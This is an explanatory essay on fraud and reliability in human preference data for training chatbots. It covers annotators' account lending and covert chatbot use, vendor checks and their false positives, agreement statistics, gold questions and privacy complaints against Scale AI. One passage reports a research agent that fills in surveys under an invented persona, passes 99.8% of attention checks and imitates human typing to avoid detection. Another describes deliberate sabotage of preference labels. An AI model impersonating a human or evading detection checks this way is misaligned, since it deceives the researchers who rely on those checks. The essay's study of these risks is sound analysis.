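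A former manager who had approved contributors' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but that nobody checked whether the contributors had them. The manager also recalled Scale's allocation team putting 800 spammers into one team. Former contractors said that many spammers were paid for nonsense because supervisors could not catch them all, and that some of those they caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

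Scale's countermeasures were crude. In various memos, it told supervisors to reject or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such rules exclude honest specialists along with spammers, and give both groups a reason to rent an account based in another country.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. The former workers were describing the work submitted to Scale, so both accounts could be partly true. Paying for nonsense suggests that Scale had not spotted it by payday, but Scale could still have removed it before delivery. A count of the spam in the batches Google received would show whether the safeguards worked, but neither company has published one.

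Checking degrees would have helped, but a vendor also has to give the work to the people whose degrees it checked. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, by the sociologist Casilli, cites an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored into highly qualified people whom Scale had recruited as "AI tutors". Thousands of them reportedly sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. Casilli's essay is a polemic that compares Scale to a Ponzi scheme. Still, if the account is right, a vendor in Scale's position could show a client genuine degrees from thousands of people who had done none of the work.

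### Annotators who use AI

On the OpenAI projects Cox described, using AI is the quickest way to get fired. One contractor said people lose their jobs for it "all the time" and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another, who admitted using AI, shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had felt no joy in the job and had "just needed a little boost".

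Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company told him it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

According to an internal document, reviewers on these projects may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. They must not tell the annotator what made them suspicious, since that would help cheats avoid detection.

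The secrecy makes sense for catching people, but it leaves an innocent annotator with no way to respond. For example, someone who has always used a lot of dashes can't explain this habit if nobody tells them the dashes looked suspicious. Reviewers don't learn much from their mistakes either. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether AI wrote them, and one told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But nobody in the channel knows who really wrote the text, so they could all have the same wrong idea of what AI writing looks like.

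Asking a chatbot for a suggestion can influence an annotator's labels, even when the annotator makes the final decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, where people can reasonably disagree. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a language model and were free to change them. They often accepted the suggestions, and the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. The suggestions also made annotators more confident, but not faster.

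This is a serious problem for preference data because if annotators ask a chatbot which answer is better, the laboratory pays for human preferences and gets a mixture of human and machine ones. Grading a model against that mixture can also make it look better than it is. In the same experiment, some models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) were as much as 0.56 higher on individual labels when graded against AI-assisted labels instead of labels from people working alone.

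### How common AI use is

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known early estimate of AI use among crowd workers. The researchers asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. Using typing records and a classifier that recognised ChatGPT's writing, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study on Prolific, another platform popular with academics, the group estimated that about 30% of workers given no instructions about AI used it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by about half.

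More recent results differ widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Its checks flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) for using AI, and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). All of the participants were in the United States, and requesters had approved more than 98% of their previous work, so a good record on a platform does little to rule out AI use. With samples this small, the true figure for Prolific could easily be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

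In a larger study reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a chatbot had probably written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a 13th company. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, so it benefits from the finding that good suppliers can keep AI out. A laboratory buys from particular vendors, so the gap between the 13th company and the others matters more to it than the average does.

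These studies count only people whose AI use a detector can find. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested how well AI can avoid detection by building an agent that fills in surveys by itself, with an invented age, education and background, and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It can also move the mouse like a person, type its answers one key at a time with plausible mistakes and corrections, and wait on a page for as long as a person would take to read it.

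Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and two later papers overstate the danger by confusing separate risks. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. They have a point, since an agent's ability to pass as human doesn't prove that many people use one. But a low detection rate is weak evidence that few people do, because a detector will miss the best agents. Models have also improved a great deal since Westwood built his agent.

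None of the studies measured annotators at the large AI data vendors. A lawyer earning $100 an hour has more to lose than someone filling in a survey for a dollar or two, but also earns more by letting an agent do the work. The dismissals on OpenAI's projects show that some annotators use AI, and the survey results suggest that the rate could differ greatly between vendors.

### What each check catches

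Identity checks compare an official document with a live image of the applicant's face. They work well against forged documents and against one person opening several accounts under different names. A check at sign-up doesn't stop an owner from lending the account to someone else later, because the real owner takes the check. Repeating the face check during work is more effective, since the owner has to be available when it happens, but an owner who takes 60% of the earnings has a good reason to be available. Platforms also look for VPNs, but the Kenyan workers in AlgorithmWatch's investigation got around this with residential proxies. Location checks can flag honest annotators who are travelling or who use a VPN for privacy.

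Closely related internet addresses may also be a sign that some participants are working together. *A Penny for Your Prompts* found such addresses among 40.8% of participants on Mechanical Turk and none on Prolific. These participants could also live in the same student residence, so a vendor needs other evidence before it bans anyone.

Timing is easy to measure and catches people who click without reading. Nobody can read two answers totaling 800 words in ten seconds, for example. But a cheat can wait before clicking, and an annotator who follows a chatbot's suggestions may take as long as one who works alone, as the experiment with suggested labels found. The best annotators are the ones at risk of a false accusation, because a specialist may see at once that an answer contains a fatal mistake.

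Typing records show whether someone wrote a text gradually or pasted it in. Pasting is suspicious but has innocent causes, such as drafting in another program or using dictation software because of a disability. Anyone can get around the check by typing out a chatbot's answer from a phone. A preference comparison may need only one click, which leaves no typing to examine.

Screen monitoring covers more of what an annotator does. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises an August 2026 notice from Outlier that allows screenshots about once a minute on monitored projects, and video in some circumstances. A screenshot every minute has roughly a one-in-six chance of catching a chatbot window open for ten seconds. If the annotator opens it ten times, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 84%. However, the annotator can photograph the two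 answers with a phone and ask a chatbot there, and the monitored screen will look normal.

The screenshots can also mislead. They may include other tabs, private messages and notifications, and a contractor may have a chatbot open for a reason unrelated to the task. Under Outlier's notice, an automated detection can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Other platforms monitor the person as well as the screen. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to record a contractor's full screen and to use the camera for facial geometry and eye tracking. Eye tracking might reveal that a contractor keeps looking down at something, but it could be notes rather than a phone.

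AI detectors estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays by people taking an English exam as a foreign language, and on average the detectors wrongly classed about 61% of the essays as AI-written. Such errors are a particular problem for vendors, who hire all over the world. Detectors have since improved, and Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on longer passages, so a total ban on detectors may now be too cautious. But an annotator's critique is often only a sentence or two, which gives any detector little text to analyze.

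When few annotators cheat, many of the people flagged by even a good detector are innocent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of annotators who use AI and wrongly flags 2% of those who don't. If 8% of a vendor's 500 annotators use AI, as on Prolific in the small survey, the detector catches 36 of the 40 users and wrongly flags about nine of the other 460, so one in five of the people it flags is innocent. If only 1% use AI, it catches four or five users and wrongly flags about ten other people. Roughly two in three of those flagged are then innocent, and a vendor that fired them all would lose more honest annotators than cheats.

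AI-text detectors can't check a bare choice between two answers, because it contains no writing. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the workers' answers with each other. Two careful people should agree more often than chance, but so will two people who both copy a chatbot. The method therefore measures how much agreement remains after allowing for the chatbot's own answers to the same tasks. Only people who think for themselves will still show agreement after this adjustment. The method needs several people to judge each task, so it would be useless for an order in which each comparison goes to one annotator.

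Live interviews test whether a candidate can talk about the subject without preparation. They should catch someone with an invented chemistry degree, provided the interviewer asks good follow-up questions and the candidate isn't reading answers from a chatbot. They can't establish whether the same person will log in to do the work next week. They may also turn away capable people who are nervous or struggle with spoken English. Vendors increasingly use AI interviewers, which cost them little to repeat but take up candidates' time. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, workers for Scale said they had to do repeated, unpaid AI interviews to qualify for assignments, and several suspected that the company was using the recordings to train AI.

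Vendors sometimes accuse the wrong people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes Scale documents that marked individual contractors as "cheating" and listed others whom the company had "mistakenly banned". Anyone with the link could open the documents, and outsiders could edit some of them. Scale deserves credit for recording its mistakes, but a list that strangers can change isn't a sound basis for deciding whose labels to throw away.

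### Deliberately bad answers

All of these checks test for a false identity, a lack of effort or the use of AI. The contractor who told Cox about picking the worst answers said they sometimes did so to sabotage the models, having felt guilty about the work when they started. That contractor might pass every check, because a saboteur can use their real name, read both answers carefully and write every word themselves.

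The damage depends on how many of the other annotators are honest. Suppose careful annotators prefer answer A to a similar answer B 80% of the time. In the standard reward model, the difference between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is preferred, so a model trained on enough of these choices should learn a difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If 2% of annotators always reverse the careful choice, the share preferring A falls to 78.8% and the difference to about 1.31. This small change supports the contractor's own doubt that the sabotage made much difference.

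Sabotage would matter a great deal in a small group of specialists. If an order uses 50 oncologists and ten of them reverse their choices, the share preferring A drops to 68% and the difference to about 0.75, little more than half what it should be. Laboratories are buying more specialist work, and vendors have fewer people to choose from for it. Hidden gold questions are a better defence here than any identity check, because a saboteur who can't recognise them will get them wrong.

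### The complaints against Scale AI

Vendors could close some of the gaps by monitoring their annotators more closely, but European law may limit how closely. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale over its treatment of Outlier workers, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing workers to undergo biometric checks before they can earn money.

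According to noyb's complaints, Outlier runs advertising and analytics trackers on its website while people work, makes workers repeatedly verify their faces through a company called Persona, and failed to answer workers who asked for copies of their data. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that up to 19 trackers allegedly monitor workers, and that some of them record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a work session.

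Scale told The Register that the allegations were unfounded, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. According to Popular AI's summary of its reply to Reuters, Scale said that it monitors people to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay contributors accurately, and that contributors switch on the screen recording themselves. No regulator has ruled yet. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no single authority leads the case because Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so a decision could come from any of the four countries.

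Of the three practices, a face check can help show who is working, and a session recording could show a reviewer whether the annotator scrolled through both answers before choosing. The third, which noyb alleges, is telling TikTok or Facebook which page an annotator has open. This does nothing to improve the labels, and Scale could stop doing it without weakening any of its checks. Monitoring data often reaches outside companies. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace monitoring platforms, and all nine passed details that identified workers to other companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

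The face checks raise a harder legal question because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. A company usually needs the person's explicit and freely given consent, and people who would lose their income by refusing may not be able to consent freely. In its notice, Scale justifies screen monitoring by its "legitimate interests" instead of consent. Contributors may refuse the monitoring, but they then can't do paid work on projects that require it. Scale can reasonably argue that its clients need protection from the account trade, though noyb can reasonably reply that the law requires the least intrusive method that works, and lent accounts remain on sale despite the face checks.

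### How clinical trials record who did what

Clinical trials rely more on establishing beforehand who may do which task than on watching people work. Before a US drug trial begins at a hospital, the sponsor must get a signed statement from the investigator and a CV or other evidence of qualifications. The statement names the trial sites and the doctors who will help. The sponsor can check a doctor's licence with the medical board that issued it, which has no stake in whether the trial goes ahead.

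ICH E6(R3) lets the investigator delegate tasks only to staff with suitable qualifications and training, and the investigator must keep a record of the delegation. This is usually a log of each person's name, signature, tasks and dates. For example, it might show that a nurse may measure blood pressure from 3 March to 30 June but may not decide whether a side effect is serious. A monitor who finds the nurse's signature under such a decision can then see that the nurse wasn't authorised to make it. Under the standard, the investigator may keep simpler records for less important tasks, and sometimes none for routine care.

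US rules on electronic signatures address a problem very similar to account lending. A company must verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature, and it may never reassign that signature to anyone else. If the signature relies on a password instead of biometrics, the company must run the system so that using someone else's signature requires at least two people to collaborate. The owner of an Outlier account and the person renting it are already collaborating, so this rule wouldn't stop them.

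A nurse in a clinical trial could also share a password, but she is less likely to because her colleagues know her, a monitor may visit the clinic, and she could lose her licence. An annotator at home has no colleagues in the room and often no licence to lose. This weakens the comparison with trials, and paperwork alone can't make up for the difference. A delegation log also can't show that the right person paid attention.

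But vendors could copy the log itself at little cost. For the earlier order of 100,000 comparisons, it would need 500 rows, each with the annotator's name, the evidence of their qualifications, who confirmed it with the university or licensing board, and the tasks and dates the vendor approved. At 15 minutes a row and $50 an hour, this would cost $6,250, or less than 1% of the annotators' pay. Such a log would have helped at Bulba Experts, where, by the former manager's account, nobody was checking degrees.

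## Measuring whether judgements are reliable

A delegation log would list all ten random choosers in the example order with their real names and degrees, so the vendor has to examine their choices to find them. When both replies to a prompt are passable, there is no right answer to mark against, and the vendor can only compare one judgement with another. The second judgement may come from another annotator, from the same annotator on another day, or from whoever wrote an answer key.

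### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It overstates how reliable they are because annotators also agree by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose the better answer in each pair will agree half the time on average.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

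Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two annotators would reach by chance if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose two annotators mark 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, and each marks 90 of them safe. Both mark 83 answers safe and three unsafe, so their raw agreement is 86%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The low figure is fair, because they agreed on only three of the 17 answers that at least one of them marked unsafe.

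Kappa can also be low when nothing is wrong. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero. A single rejection is too little evidence to tell whether the annotators would recognise a bad pair.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

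α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In the safety example, D_o is 0.14. The two annotators produced 200 labels, 180 of them "safe". Two labels drawn at random from these would differ 18.1% of the time, so D_e is 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.14/0.181, or about 0.23. Alpha suits vendors better than kappa because it allows any number of annotators and items that some annotators never saw. Its inventor, Klaus Krippendorff, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

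Both measures have weighted versions for graded scales. These versions treat "A is much better" versus "B is much better" as a bigger disagreement than "A is slightly better" versus "B is slightly better".

### Agreement rates in real preference data

Early experiments at OpenAI showed that agreement is hard to get. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent Scale AI instructions and about 100 example comparisons. On choices between four texts, where random guessing would produce 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with Scale's annotators 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. The researchers noted that their own low agreement complicated Scale's quality control.

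Annotators were more consistent when choosing between two texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if the two answers win equally often. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so passing the test did not by itself produce higher agreement.

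More recent figures vary widely. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed the individual judgements behind two public datasets and found a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 for a later HelpSteer dataset, which NVIDIA built with annotators from two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. They attribute the high figure partly to strict recruitment and partly to how they processed the data afterwards.

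Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This filtering can produce high measured agreement even from random judgements. If five people pick among the six options at random, the closest three picks always lie within two points of each other, so every pair is kept, and the weighted kappa of those three picks is about 0.89. With only three random pickers, the rule discards 72% of the pairs, but kappa for the rest is still about 0.83.

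The HelpSteer3 annotators were clearly not choosing at random, since reward models trained on their choices beat earlier ones on two benchmarks. But the kappa of 0.890 is not evidence of this, because it was calculated after filtering. A laboratory that receives an agreement figure from a vendor should ask for the figure before any removals and the share of judgements the vendor removed. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, reports an alpha of 0.701 and discloses that 15% of the samples were removed because the annotators could not agree.

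Even one person's choices are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the true overall rate could be from about 57% to 78%. Still, the researchers distrusted the weaker preferences enough to test their models only on the strong ones.

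### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Agreement figures describe a group, but a vendor also needs to know which annotators are good. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy and the right answers together. In their example, several anaesthetists had assessed the same patients' fitness for surgery, and nobody knew the right answers.

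The method runs in a loop.

1. Take the majority vote on each item as the provisional right answer.
2. For each annotator, work out how often they record each label when the provisional answer is A, and how often when it is B.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that A is right for each item, which gives accurate annotators more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

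Weighting answers by each annotator's accuracy can favour the minority answer. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is right is 0.144/0.180, or 80%.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has a right answer and that judges make their mistakes independently. Preference data can break both assumptions. The method will rate a minority who consistently prefer short answers as inaccurate. If three annotators copy the same chatbot, their agreement will raise their estimated accuracy and lower that of an honest annotator who disagrees with them. The method also needs several judgements of each item, which the example order lacks.

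### Gold questions

The vendor doesn't need this overlap if it uses gold questions, because it has already written an answer to compare with each annotator's. Suppose it mixes ten gold questions into each annotator's work on the example order and sets a pass mark of eight.

If a test requires at least eight right answers to ten two-way questions, an annotator who chooses at random passes about 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers meet that mark. The test would therefore usually catch nine or ten out of ten such annotators.

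If honest annotators match the key 80% of the time, each has a 30.2% chance of getting eight right, a 26.8% chance of getting nine and a 10.7% chance of getting ten, so they pass 68% of the time and fail 32%. The test therefore flags about 158 of the 490 honest annotators, and roughly 94% of the people it flags are honest. Throwing out all the flagged annotators' work would discard about 31,600 honest comparisons to remove about 1,900 random ones.

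An 80% match with the answer key is realistic for ordinary comparisons. Two people who each match the key 80% of the time, and make independent mistakes, agree with each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, slightly less often than the InstructGPT annotators did.

The vendor can avoid most false flags by choosing questions with obvious answers. If honest annotators match the key 95% of the time, only about six of them fall below a pass mark of eight. Raising the pass mark cancels this benefit because more honest annotators then fail.

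| Pass mark | Honest annotators' match with the key | Honest annotators flagged, of 490 | Random choosers flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 158 | 9.5 |
| 8 of 10 | 95% | 6 | 9.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 95% | 42 | 9.9 |
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 197 | 10.0 |

Real projects use strict standards. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, admitted only annotators who got at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which collected preferences between videos, made 5% of the pairs hidden tests and discarded all data from anyone who failed. In the example order, 5% would be ten test questions per person. If one miss counted as a failure, the vendor would lose 40% of its honest annotators even with easy questions.

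Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question looks like ordinary work and has an answer that is certain. They recommend using at least a few tens of gold questions, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. They found suitable questions by selecting the comparisons that a reward model judged with the most confidence. On most of six public datasets, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest.

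They then tried such questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Some got real comparisons as gold questions, and others got the kind common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option". The gap in accuracy on the rest of the work between people who passed and people who failed was larger with the real comparisons. This makes sense because someone skimming the page can still notice an instruction that looks out of place.

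Easy questions mainly test attention. An annotator may spot a nonsensical reply at once but know too little tax law to choose between two plausible ones. Letting a reward model pick the questions adds another weakness, because questions that are easy for an AI model are probably easy for an annotator's chatbot too.

### Repeated questions and unequal models

When no answer is certain to be right, a vendor can show annotators the same comparison twice to check whether they choose consistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend this over having an expert recheck the work in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). On three of the four datasets they studied, most comparisons were so close that even an ideal expert would need to inspect hundreds of an annotator's choices to judge how careful that person was. Repeats avoid the problem of differing tastes because each annotator's choices are compared only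 with their own earlier ones.

Repeating questions helps identify careless annotators only if careful ones rarely change their answers. Someone choosing at random repeats a choice 50% of the time. If a careful annotator did so 95% of the time, a few repeats would be enough to tell them apart. But people in the three-day retest repeated their choices only 68% of the time, which is no more often than two different annotators would agree with each other if each matched an answer key 80% of the time. Repeating a question sooner would probably raise the figure, though partly because people would remember what they clicked. Repeating questions also fails to catch people who choose badly but consistently, such as someone who always picks the longer answer or a saboteur who reliably picks the worse one.

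*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a check that needs no repeated comparisons or answer key, in which the two answers come from different models, one better than the other. Attentive people will choose the better model's answers more often, while random choosers will pick each model half the time. Cai and Li designed this for ordinary chatbot users, but it would suit the example order well. If careful annotators prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, each will choose it about 140 times in 200 comparisons, against about 100 for a random chooser. A cut-off at 120 would misclassify well under 1% of either group. Ten ordinary gold questions would misclassify 32% of honest annotators.

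The laboratory has to know how much better the stronger model is. An annotator who picks it 60% of the time might be judging carefully between two models of similar quality, or might be paying attention to only a fifth of the comparisons and guessing on the rest, when the models are so unequal that the better one should always win. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate the difference in quality. The method assumes that annotators have similar tastes and see similar prompts, so someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style will look careless.

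### Audits of public preference data

Outsiders can't inspect what vendors deliver to the laboratories, but they can inspect the few datasets the laboratories have published. The best known is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset from 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers have used it to train more than 200 models.

For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, then marked which of two replies was more harmful. They had no definition of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the replies that the workers had judged less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained why the request was a problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by printing symbols or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful,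 and the workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

The crowdworkers may have answered every question correctly, but the buyer had asked them to compare two replies, and often both were bad. Perfect scores on gold questions and a kappa of 1 would not have exposed this flaw in the task. NVIDIA later gave its annotators the option "Neither response is valid" and removed any pair for which even one person chose it.

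Other audits search the same dataset for conflicting choices. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a method of searching for similar records whose choices follow opposite rules, as when one annotator rewards a refusal and another rewards a full answer to nearly the same request. An arbitrator confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the pairs it checked, which exposed 3,873 flawed records. Filters that score each record on its own missed over 99% of them. The 41% applies only to pairs the method had already flagged as suspicious, so it is not an error rate for the whole dataset.

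*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a much bleaker estimate, classing 38.97% of the Helpful and Harmless labels as noise, along with 3.58% for HelpSteer and 47.77% for SHP, a collection of choices from online forums. The SHP figure is hard to accept as a rate of wrong choices. If 47.77% of the labels were reversed at random, no model could predict more than about 52% of them, and published reward models do much better than that.

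*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) audits preference data automatically, using an independent reward model to flag pairs where the preferred answer scores lower than the rejected one. This quickly finds pairs worth rereading. But reward models are themselves trained on people's preferences, so a disagreement doesn't establish whether the annotator or the model was wrong.

### Consistent answers that may not be preferences

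Agreement and repeat tests measure reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is whether it measures the right thing. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high are reliable but not valid.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training on people's choices with a reward model. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In one public dataset, a single annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, an annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's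 safety systems at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0.

Wording effects of this size were fairly common. On three pairs of prompts that only one researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The annotators may have seen real differences between the prompts, however. On average they rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the second.

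Ghafouri and colleagues also compared consistent annotators with inconsistent ones. The consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out like random noise. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The headline figure of 18.6% appears to be two results added together. In the simulation with five raters per prompt, using only consistent annotators reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only inconsistent ones reversed it on 11. The filtering itself therefore seems to account for about 11%. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as drugs or privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who rates a mild question about drugs at 10 and a dangerous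 one at 90 will score as inconsistent, though they may be a more careful judge than someone who rates everything about drugs at 90 and scores as consistent. Counting such uniformly high raters as consistent could by itself produce part of the link between consistency and severity.

The broader argument holds despite these problems. Measuring consistency won't identify cases where one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, since each may apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the instructions, which would find such differences. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators makes a better reward model. In the 2020 summarisation project, excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help.

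Annotators who share working conditions may also share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work changes what people reward, for example by making them favour replies that offer immediate comfort. If a fifth of all judgements come from annotators under this strain, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting reply, the overall preference for that reply rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't remove the shift. Measuring agreement between annotators won't reveal it either if those under strain all lean the same way.

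Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested this on preference data. Their paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, with invented numbers to show how the effect would work. Most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderators, who see far worse material than most people comparing chatbot answers. A vendor could run a cheap first test by checking whether its annotators' choices drift over a long session or after a run of disturbing prompts.

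HelpSteer3 hints that vendors differ in how firmly their annotators judge. Scale's annotators mostly gave firm judgements, while Translated's more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators to be decisive, but Translated handled the prompts in languages other than English, and the answers to those prompts may have been closer in quality.

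### Disagreement as information

By default, all of these measures treat disagreement as a fault. Zhang and colleagues dispute this. They examined comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where annotators had preferred different answers, and sorted the likely causes into ten types. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. For example, when someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one annotator may prefer a 356-word answer and another a 53-word one. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

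The researchers inferred these causes from the answers, and the annotators might have given others. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected annotators' written reasons, only 5.9% of which mentioned style. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the second analysis counted length and complexity separately from style and, under its guidelines, annotators were to focus on substance.

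If the disagreement is real, discarding it harms the model. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predict a clear winner even where people are split, so a chatbot trained on them learns to please one side. Their reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, was better at recognising divisive comparisons. Training such a model requires the individual votes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collects ratings from many people for each answer to an open-ended question, so that researchers can study the spread of opinion.

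A vendor can respect differences in taste and still look for careless work. It should keep both votes when two annotators disagree about the necklace, but if one of them also prefers a nonsensical reply to a sensible one, taste is unlikely to explain that choice. Close calls should be kept out of the gold questions, partly because the vendor would otherwise be failing people for their opinions.

### Adjudication committees in clinical trials

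Clinical trials also rely on judgements about which honest experts can disagree. For example, a cardiologist may have to decide whether a patient had a small heart attack by interpreting a blood test and an ambiguous heart tracing. Large trials often send such cases to an adjudication committee of specialists who had no part in treating the patients.

A typical committee works from a charter, written before the trial starts, that defines each event. Staff assemble the patient's records and remove anything that would reveal which treatment the patient received. Two members classify the case separately, and if they differ, a third member or the full committee decides. ICH E6(R3) advises that these committees normally be blinded to the treatment, even when the trial's doctors and patients are not.

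Voting before discussion is important. In the 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time overall, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that rise may be better judgement, as one person points out a mistake the other missed, and some may be deference to a confident colleague, but nobody can tell which without votes from before the discussion.

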